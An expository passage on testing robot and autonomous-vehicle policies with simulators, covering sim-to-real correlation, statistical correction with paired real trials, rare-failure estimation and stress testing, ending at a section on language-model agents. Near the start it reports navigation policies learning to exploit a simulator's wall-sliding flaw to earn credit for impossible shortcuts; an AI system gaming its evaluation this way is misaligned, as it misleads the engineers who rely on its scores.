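Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced a coefficient for the correlation between simulated and real performance to test whether a popular navigation simulator was a good guide to reality. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned the room to make a simulated copy, and had a small wheeled robot drive between marked points. They tested nine policies, each with 45 runs in the room and 45 in the copy.

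The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely. A contest held in this simulator might therefore have had a different winner than one held on real robots.

One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, so a robot could get credit for a shortcut through the wall. Policies trained with sliding learned to use it, which is a case of model exploitation.

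The researchers then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The version with no sliding and no movement error agreed best with reality:

| Measure | Original simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by directness of route | 0.603 | 0.875 |
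| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

For example, a policy with a colour camera had a route score of 0.69 in the original simulator, and one with a depth camera had 0.64. On the real robot the order was reversed, with scores of 0.44 and 0.59. In the changed simulator they scored 0.42 and 0.58, which matches the real order and is within 0.02 of each real score.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies to choose the version of the simulator and to measure its agreement with reality. There is an independent reason to turn off sliding, since real robots do not slide, but none to remove all movement error, since real robots never move perfectly. The researchers suggest that their model of the error was wrong. Nine policies are also too few for a precise estimate. Even without any selection, a correlation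 of 0.844 among nine policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.97.

### Simulated tests for policies trained on real robots

Many newer policies learn from recordings of real robots, and developers use simulation only to test them. For this purpose Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robots, and compared it with reality in about 1,500 episodes.

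The researchers used replayed actions to fit the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a drink can when it replayed the movements of a successful grasp. After the fitting, it picked up the can. The researchers also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

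For six policies on one of the robots, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.92, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.056. Simulated success was mostly lower than real success, and on tasks with drawers the average gap was 14 points. A common shortcut, measuring how well a policy predicts the actions in recordings it has not seen, had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success.

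In this study, better prediction of states went with better ranking. The researchers deliberately used worse settings for the simulated arm on the task of picking up a can:

| Error when replaying recorded actions | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|
| 0.131 | 0.031 |
| 0.267 | 0.070 |
| 0.432 | 0.100 |

Making the simulator's images more realistic did not always help. Adding a real background and real textures to the drawers, but not to the robot arm, raised the rank violation from 0.087 to 0.142. It fell to 0.050 only when the arm's textures matched too. A suspected reason is that policies do badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent.

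SIMPLER also predicted a real-world result that its makers could not have tuned it to match in advance. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of a policy that had been little affected by arm colour in simulation.

Other physics simulators have reached similar correlations on some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all its tasks. Its correlation compares tasks for a single policy, so it shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which policy is better. Success rates can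 also be similar when the behaviour is different. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but went about it differently in each.

### Testing robots inside video models

Physics simulators need a model of every object, which makes new scenes slow to build, whereas a video model can start from a photograph. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of the Veo 2 video generator that predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show after a given movement. The policy chooses its next movements based on the predicted images, the model predicts the result, and this repeats for 8 seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

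The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. They also tested the strongest version with a different background, added toys or a different object to move. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the predictions were again too low. The model had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere.

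Other video models err in the opposite direction, making tasks easier than they really are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both of the models it tested, comparing three policies on three tasks with 45 real trials in all. *GroundedDream* (2026) suggests that a model that has learned mainly from successful demonstrations may predict success even after the policy has gone wrong, so it overrates weak policies most. In *DreamTrue* (2026), some models showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. The paper's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. These last two papers used a physics simulator as the reference, so they show how well a video model matches another simulator, not a real robot.

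*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation with real robots, 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations. But its model received each policy's action sequence and only had to predict the outcome. The policies never had to react to the model's mistakes, which removes one of the main ways errors build up. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies did react to the generated images, and their ranking closely matched that of RoboArena, a public comparison on real robots. The agreement improved with more trials. Some video models still get simple comparisons wrong, and in one test in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), several ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, which does better on the real robot.

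A simulator may fail to identify the best policy even when its results correlate highly with real ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates in a physics simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. An ordinary video model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with these rates, mostly because they separated good policies from bad ones. But for the three best policies, which had rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the physics simulator, the video model predicted 67%, 69% and 67%, placing the best policy last of the three by a fraction of a point. The paper's own model ranked all eight policies correctly, and its predictions were never more than 7 points off.

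### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A few separate trials on a real robot are not enough to measure the error in a simulator's success rate and correct for it. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), a four-legged robot searched a university building for objects such as fridges and laptops. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, against 53.9% in an earlier simulated benchmark. Undetected glass walls and the camera's limited range may explain part of the difference. But with 66 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the real rate runs from about 34% to 57%, so the difference could be due to chance. The building, the objects and some of the software settings also differed from those in the benchmark.

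SureSim, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed, makes better use of real trials by pairing each one with a simulation of the same situation. It has five steps:

1. Engineers define the range of situations that matter, such as objects and starting positions, and draw a large random sample from it.
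2. They build a simulated twin of each situation and run the policy in all of them.
3. They choose a small number of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot.
4. For each of these pairs, they subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is an estimate of the simulator's bias.
5. They add this average to the average score of the large set of simulations.

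Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulations. Engineers then test it in 50 other situations, both in simulation and in reality, and it succeeds in 78% of the simulated tests and 66% of the real ones. The simulated success rate is 12 percentage points too high in these tests, so the corrected estimate of the policy's real success rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

In symbols, let $Y_i$ be the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. With $n$ pairs and $N$ additional simulations, the estimate is

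$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{simulations}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

This calculation uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. On average, the simulated scores cancel out and leave the real success rate, however inaccurate the simulator is. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired simulations in the first average, which changes the answer in the example by only 0.1 points.

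A bad simulator still makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

More simulations shrink the second term but not the first, which depends on how consistently the simulator is wrong. The average results in the example could have come from very different sets of 50 pairs:

| Pairs in which only the simulation succeeded | Pairs in which only the real robot succeeded | Estimate with approximate 95% interval |
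|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 68% ± 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 68% ± 12 |
| 14 | 8 | 68% ± 18 |
| Real trials alone, without simulation | | 66% ± 13 |

In the first row, the simulations help as much as 49 extra real trials would. In the third row, the engineers would do better to ignore the simulations. With unlimited simulations, the method beats real trials alone only if $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)$ is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. When the real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

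This correlation compares individual trials of one policy, while the sim-to-real correlation coefficient compares the averages of several policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly without predicting which of one policy's trials will fail, and in that case it is useless for the correction.

The intervals in the table rely on an approximation that can fail with few trials. SureSim instead uses a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits. For each possible value of the true average, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value on every result. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The method rules out every value for which the gambler multiplies the stake by ten, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence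 interval.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They evaluated two policies, one trained only on a tomato and the other π0, a general-purpose policy they had trained further on seven objects. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for a successful grasp. Each estimate used 60 pairs and up to 2,100 additional simulations.

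| Policy | Real score | Simulated score in the same situations | Correlation between paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | None |

The savings are modest partly because the 60 pairs limit precision. With π0 in four positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulations.

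For the case in the last row, the researchers conclude that the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. The simulator was only 5 points off on average, but it could not predict which rare failures would happen. The differences between paired scores varied twice as much as the real scores did. This is discouraging for safety, because a robot that is nearly ready for use should also fail rarely.

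The guarantee also requires that the paired and additional situations come from the same range. The researchers did not have simulated twins for thousands of real objects, so most of their additional simulations used objects from an online library. In the four-position test, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation with the real objects' twins but 0.77 with the library objects. Part of this difference may be chance. But if the library objects were harder, the estimate would be too low, and the correction would not remove that error.

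### When the simulator also chose the policy

Developers often use the same simulator to pick the best of many policies and to report how good that policy is. The reported performance is then biased upward by the optimizer's curse, because the policy that scores highest is likely to be one that the simulator overrates.

Suppose 20 policies all have a real success rate of 66%. The simulator overestimates them by 12 points on average, but its error varies between policies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest simulated score will then appear to succeed about 87% of the time. Subtracting the average error of 12 points leaves 75%, still 9 points too high.

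Running the chosen policy in more simulations doesn't help if the error comes from the simulator, because the same error will recur in every run. A second simulator helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Paired real trials of the chosen policy remove the bias, as long as the developers run them after choosing it. If they run paired trials of all 20 policies and choose the one with the best corrected result, that result will again be too high, because they are likely to choose a policy that was lucky in its real trials.

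Training a policy in the simulator is an even stronger form of selection, as the robots that slid along walls show.

The choice of simulator settings can also introduce selection bias. Badithela and colleagues adjusted their simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. This alone would make the simulated results too favourable, but the paired trials correct for it. Kadian's team had no such check because it used all of its real results to choose the settings.

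### Why a good record may not carry over to a new policy

Researchers measure a simulator's correlation with reality on a particular set of policies. The correlation can be high because those policies ranged from very poor to very good, but developers usually need to choose between new policies that are all fairly good. A new policy can also behave in ways that none of the tested ones did.

A simulator that predicts real results well in one study may do so less well in another, as happened with SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on up to nine tabletop tasks, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of instructions and the objects. Across 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials, SIMPLER's average correlation with reality was 0.40, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Two other simulators,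 VLA-Arena and REALM, reached 0.73 and 0.79.

The simulators also ranked different policies first, and none correctly predicted the best policy in both tests. When the researchers changed the scene's appearance, a policy called GR00T N1.7 did best on the real robot, and only SIMPLER ranked it first. When they changed the layout, another policy, π0.5, did best on the real robot, and only the other two simulators ranked it first.

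The fall from 0.92 to 0.40 is not due to the new policies alone, because the robot and the tasks also changed. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9. The same uncertainty applies to high correlations from small studies, including some for video models.

Training the policies briefly on simulated examples, to adapt them to the simulator's appearance, improved the agreement between simulated and real results. In REALM, this raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. With too many examples, however, the policies adapted so closely to the simulator that their weaknesses no longer matched those on the real robot.

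The braking vehicle shows that a simulator can match reality on every policy tested and still be wrong about another. Suppose three policies brake gently, at 2 m/s², starting 26, 28 and 30 m from the obstacle. They stop 1, 3 and 5 m short of it, both on the real slippery road and in a simulator with a friction of 0.7, so the replay error is zero and the correlation is 1. A fourth policy, the original one, brakes hard at 10 m. The simulator predicts a margin of 2.7 m and ranks it above the first policy, but on the real road the vehicle hits the obstacle. One paired trial of this fourth policy, with a foam block as the obstacle, would reveal the error.

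## How can rare and severe failures be found before deployment?

Suppose 1 road in 1,000 is slippery and the vehicle collides on every slippery road. Its success rate is 99.9%. A test on 300 randomly chosen roads has a 74% chance of including no slippery road, in which case the vehicle passes with a perfect score. A fleet that makes 100,000 stops a day would have about 100 collisions a day.

### What a clean test record proves

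If every trial is independent and fails with probability $F$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. The trials must also resemble deployment, since braking tests on dry roads don't show how well a car will stop on slippery ones.

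Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

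Google's whole fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, its successor, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which works out at about 3 instead of 58. That difference is much too large to be chance, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower.

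The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snow, so the data provide little evidence about icy roads. The total also combines many versions of the software, and a new version may have faults that the earlier ones lacked.

Waymo gathered this evidence after deployment. To decide whether a new version is fit for release, it relies on a separate *safety case*, a structured argument supported by tests. One of its studies reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructions provide severe situations without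 millions of miles of driving, but they test whether software avoids human mistakes and reveal little about mistakes that only software would make.

### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Simulated miles are easy to produce, but ordinary random simulation produces mostly uneventful driving. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 1% takes about 10 million samples.

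*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in deployment and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. $I(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 otherwise. After $N$ simulations drawn from $q$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

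Suppose again that 1 road in 1,000 is slippery, but the vehicle collides only on the fifth of slippery roads where the obstacle appears late. The true failure rate is then 1 in 5,000. Engineers make half of their simulated roads slippery, which is 500 times the real share, so they count each collision as 1/500 of a collision. In 1,000 simulations they would expect 500 slippery roads and 100 collisions, and $100/500/1{,}000$ gives the correct rate of 1 in 5,000. About 900 simulations are enough for a standard error of 10% of the true rate, while ordinary sampling would need about 500,000.

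Engineers seldom know beforehand which situations are dangerous. The *cross-entropy method* finds them by repeatedly simulating a batch of situations and shifting $q$ towards the most dangerous ones. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used it to study crashes with cars that change lanes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) tested it on driving events with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. As a baseline, the researchers ran 1.3 million ordinary simulations, which would contain about 13 such events. With 100,000 simulations, the cross-entropy method estimated the probability of these events more precisely than the same number of ordinary simulations did.

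The correction works only if $q$ gives some probability to every situation in which the system could fail. It also assumes that $p$ is correct. If 1 road in 100 is slippery but the engineers assume 1 in 1,000, their estimate will be ten times too low, however many simulations they run.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Some methods look for failures without estimating how often they occur. In *falsification*, engineers define a score for how close the system came to failing, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and an optimisation algorithm varies the scenario to make that score as bad as possible. For the vehicle that brakes at 10 m, the search would pick the slipperiest road allowed, which would teach engineers little because they already know that cars crash on sheet ice.

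*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. If a friction of 0.7 is the most common and other values are rarer the further they are from it, the search would end just below 0.51, where the vehicle first fails to stop. That is a much more useful finding, because such roads are ordinary. Formally, the search chooses a sequence of disturbances $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' movements, to solve

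$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure at time } T.$$

Adversarial training uses a similar opponent to improve a policy, but in a stress test the system stays fixed.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search worked as follows:

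1. A statistical model of US air traffic, learned from radar data, supplied the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft.
2. The simulator drew the pilots' manoeuvres at random. The search chose the seeds of its random number generator, so it could select manoeuvres and replay them without access to the inner workings of ACAS X.
3. Each run earned a large reward for a near collision. Otherwise it lost points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft had stayed. Every improbable manoeuvre also cost points.
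4. A tree search then spent more runs on the opening manoeuvres that had scored best.

For encounters between three aircraft, the researchers used a simpler model in which the aircraft started on a circle, heading for its centre. They also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed.

| Search | Starting situations | Runs per situation | Situations with a failure |
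|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no failures in the same computing time.

The most useful discovery was a case in which ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, told three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers of ACAS X already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design problems.

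The 18% in the first row can't be read as a collision risk, because the search started from situations likely to lead to trouble and then looked for the worst manoeuvres. In about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, roughly 20% fewer than TCAS. Random or importance sampling is needed to estimate how often a system fails, because stress testing only shows how it can fail.

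Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, searched for inconsistencies in the flight paths that an aircraft's navigation software predicts. Their search found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. But *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither stress testing nor failure-rate estimation can guarantee that a system is safe, because neither necessarily covers every scenario. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only within a mathematical model, which engineers usually have to simplify.

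### Artefacts and blind spots

A search for failures can exploit a simulator's errors by favouring scenarios that look more dangerous in the simulator than they are, much as a planner can favour plans that look better than they are. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found depended on a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Real pilots would have received a traffic alert well before that. The simulator did not model how alerts affect pilots, so the researchers think such cases are even rarer than it predicted. For another failure, they could not tell whether aircraft would ever reach the positions it started from.

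Changing a system in response to such artefacts can make it worse. For example, if ACAS X intervened earlier to prevent sudden manoeuvres, it would also give more unnecessary alerts.

Failures that the simulator leaves out are a more serious problem, because nothing draws attention to them. In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the initial instruction and three seconds after later ones. The search therefore could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who took ten seconds to react. Similarly, if all the roads in a simulator have a friction of at least 0.4, a search will never find a failure that happens only on a road with a friction of 0.3.

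Engineers can at least check simulated failures on a test track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, generated test cases in simulation and ran some of them on a track with a real autonomous vehicle. They concluded that simulation can identify good cases for track tests. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) also reports a recommendation to use several simulators. Track tests of predicted failures can only expose false alarms, so engineers should also run some cases that the simulator predicts will be safe, to look for failures it missed.

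### Making the world model wrong on purpose

Most of these methods test a system in difficult situations without checking what it believes about them. Engineers can instead use four methods to deliberately create a mismatch between the system's beliefs and its actual situation, and measure how much harm the mismatch does.

Testers can **change the environment without telling the agent**. Many published results come from tests of this kind, including those on the humanoid robot whose simulated links were 20% heavier than its safety filter assumed and the four-legged robot that walked across oily plastic. These tests are easy to run, but they usually cover only a few hand-picked changes.

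**Corrupting the world model by a known amount.** Suppose the road's true friction is 0.4, and the vehicle starts to brake when the remaining distance equals its predicted stopping distance plus a margin of 2.7 m. Engineers raise the friction value in its model step by step:

| Friction in the model | Overestimate | Result on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | Stops 2.7 m short |
| 0.45 | 12.5% | Stops 1.3 m short |
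| 0.50 | 25% | Stops 0.2 m short |
| 0.55 | 37.5% | Collision at 2.5 m/s |
| 0.60 | 50% | Collision at 3.5 m/s |
| 0.70 | 75% | Collision at 4.7 m/s |

The vehicle tolerates friction estimates that are up to 27% too high, and beyond that the harm rises steeply. Engineers can compare this limit with the errors they find when they measure friction. If their estimates are sometimes 50% too high, the vehicle needs a wider margin.

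However, the size of an error is not enough to predict its effect. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lambert and colleagues on a learned model of a pole balancing on a cart. Lambert and colleagues used an optimiser to find changes to the model's last layer that made the controller perform much worse without worsening the model's fit to its validation data. Testing with random errors in a model may therefore badly underestimate the harm that an equally large error could do.

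Corrupting an agent's predictions can also show whether the agent uses them at all. In another experiment that the survey describes, researchers corrupted the imagined futures of a robot system called LingBot-VA, with little effect on its task performance. Improving the predictions of such a system would probably do little for safety. These published experiments tested deliberate attacks or single interventions, but a curve of physical harm against a range of known errors, like the one in the table, is still mostly a proposal.

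**Moving the agent to an independently built simulator.** There are published comparisons of this kind, including the one in which three simulators ranked different manipulation policies first. Wang and colleagues propose a more precise version for planners. From the same starting point, engineers would score a fixed set of plans both in the agent's world model and in an independent simulator or test site. The *selection regret* is the difference in real value between the best plan $\tau^*$ and the plan $\hat\tau$ that the agent picks:

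$$\text{regret} = U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

$U_{\text{ref}}$ is a plan's value in the independent reference. Suppose the vehicle can start braking at 8, 10 or 18 m, and loses 1 point per metre of that distance and 100 points for a collision. Its model has a friction of 0.7, so it picks 8 m. If the reference has a friction of 0.3, that plan scores −108 and braking at 18 m scores −18, so the regret is 90.

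If the set had contained only the plans at 8 and 10 m, the vehicle would have picked the slightly better of two collisions, and the regret would have been zero. Wang and colleagues therefore want such tests to measure how often no plan was acceptable and how often the planner failed to propose a known safe one. Their protocol is a recommendation, and they found no established standard for such comparisons.

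**Engineers can look for failures by removing an assumption that the agent relies on.** One published test doubled the speed of the rover's neural network, which broke an assumption behind its side protection. Wang and colleagues recommend doing this systematically, with delayed alerts, faulty sensors, disabled monitors and backup controllers that are unavailable when the system needs them. Engineers can only remove assumptions they have noticed, but listing them for the test may reveal others they had overlooked.

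### Deployment in stages

Only the real world contains every effect that simulators leave out. Staged deployment tests agents there while limiting the damage a failure can do. Wang and colleagues recommend moving from recordings and simulation to restricted test sites, with explicit rules for when a person takes over. Developers of driverless cars have long tested them with trained drivers behind the wheel. When a driver intervenes, engineers can work out afterwards whether the car would otherwise have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock describe.

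Another option is *shadow mode*, in which the system receives real sensor data and makes decisions, but a person or an older version stays in control. This puts nobody at risk, but because the system's decisions have no effect, engineers don't see the situations they would have led to. A vehicle in shadow mode might decide to brake too late on a slippery road, but the driver would already have slowed down, so engineers wouldn't learn that the vehicle's plan would have failed.

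A stage without serious failures justifies only a small expansion. After $n$ trips without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $3/n$, so the next $m$ trips could bring up to $3m/n$ failures on average. If the next stage is ten times as long, it could bring up to 30. To keep that number to one, each stage can be only a third as long as all the earlier trips combined. Starting from 1,000 trips, a developer would need 28 such stages to reach three million in total.

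Developers expand much faster than this, so they have to rely on other evidence. Near misses, hard braking and interventions are more common than injuries and can give an earlier warning, but they help only if they have the same causes as the severe failures. For example, a vehicle that always brakes gently on dry roads will have no near misses before its first emergency stop on ice.

Some failures also depend on the size of the fleet. A small pilot could not have revealed the backlog of robotaxi requests during the San Francisco blackout.

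Delaying deployment has drawbacks too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents the argument that widespread use would let autonomous cars learn faster and become safer sooner. This argument is strong for a system that already causes less harm than the people it replaces, but much weaker for one whose rate of severe failures nobody can yet estimate, or whose failures could affect many people at once.

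Updates make the evidence from earlier stages less reliable. A new world model can change which plans look best, how often a monitor raises an alarm and whether the backup still works with the main controller. Wang and colleagues call testing across versions the largest gap in evaluating systems during operation. They recommend comparing each new version with the previous one on a fixed set of old cases, newly discovered dangers and shadow-mode recordings. They also recommend practising rolling back to the old version.

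### What current benchmarks leave out

Two recent reviews found that benchmarks rarely connect a wrong prediction to the harm it causes. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that common measures of traffic prediction, such as the average distance between predicted and actual positions, are unrelated to safety. A 1 m error may be harmless on an empty road but fatal next to a cyclist.

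In their own tests, automated judges scored six video models on faults such as objects that appear from nowhere or float in the air, and none averaged even 3 out of 4. They also count robot controllers as world models. One of these, RoboGen, violated physical constraints, for example through collisions, in 5 of 11 tasks. Another, Octo, put the right object on its target in 16% of the example tasks and in none of 75 new ones. These results show that faults are common, but most measure unrealistic images or failed tasks, and none estimates how much damage the faults would do.

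In a survey citing 163 works, Wang and colleagues found that separate studies cover separate parts of the process. Studies of world models report prediction errors without showing which errors changed a plan. Studies of planners rarely record the predicted futures that led to a choice. Driving and robot benchmarks count collisions but usually don't record what the system had predicted. Studies of monitors report how well they detect trouble, often without showing whether the alarm came early enough to prevent harm. None of the benchmarks they examined measured all of these together under one definition of danger.

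As a result, researchers can rarely tell whether a false prediction caused a collision in a benchmark. The vehicle may have predicted the collision but had no better option, as often happened with the simulated robot whose safety margin was too wide. Wang and colleagues propose a common record for each run, with the observations, the predicted results of every plan considered, the chosen action, what happened, and any alarm or intervention. Researchers could then replace the false prediction with the true one, run the planner again, and see whether it would have avoided the harm.

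Benchmarks also handle severity poorly. A random set of test cases may contain few dangerous ones, while a set chosen for danger doesn't show how often such cases occur unless researchers reweight the results. An update that prevents many scraped bumpers but causes a few more deaths can improve a system's overall collision rate while making the system more dangerous. Similarly, a model's confidence can be accurate on average but far too high in the rare situations where a mistake would be fatal.

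## Do the lessons from robots hold for language-model agents?

A robot's simulator contains a friction value that engineers can look up and correct. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by writing commands, clicking buttons or sending messages, usually has no separate simulator. Any expectations it has about what a command will do are implicit in the same network that chooses the command. So it is unclear whether such an agent has a world model at all.

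### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices.

Each goal in the theorem is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. Let $n$ be the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of success at each goal must be at least $1-f$ times the best possible chance, where $f$ is its failure rate.

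The proof relies on giving the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose researchers want to know how likely a download is to fail. They set a goal that the agent can achieve either by making 50 attempts of which at most $k$ fail or by making 50 attempts of which more than $k$ fail. The agent has to commit to one at the start, and a competent agent commits to the likelier one. The researchers then vary $k$ to find where the agent switches. If it switches at about 5, the probability of failure must be about 10%.

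If $p$ is the true probability of some result and $\hat p$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat p - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

With a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 50 steps, the error is at most 0.11 for a result that happens half the time. For a result that happens 1% of the time, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may act as though the result were impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most half that probability would take goals of about 880 steps. A very capable agent can therefore still be wrong about a rare failure.

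The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not cover irreversible harm, and neither does the guarantee for domain randomization.

Language-model agents do not fit these assumptions well. They see only a few files or web pages at a time, and software updates change how their environment works. They also enter a different environment for almost every task, while the theorem is about an agent that is already competent in a single environment. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, not on language models. The method worked even when the agent failed completely at some goals. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy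 encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A variant of this method could help separate false beliefs from bad goals. It assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, then recovers that model, whether or not the model is accurate. It can't prove that the agent has a world model, because it assumes one.

### How well language models predict software

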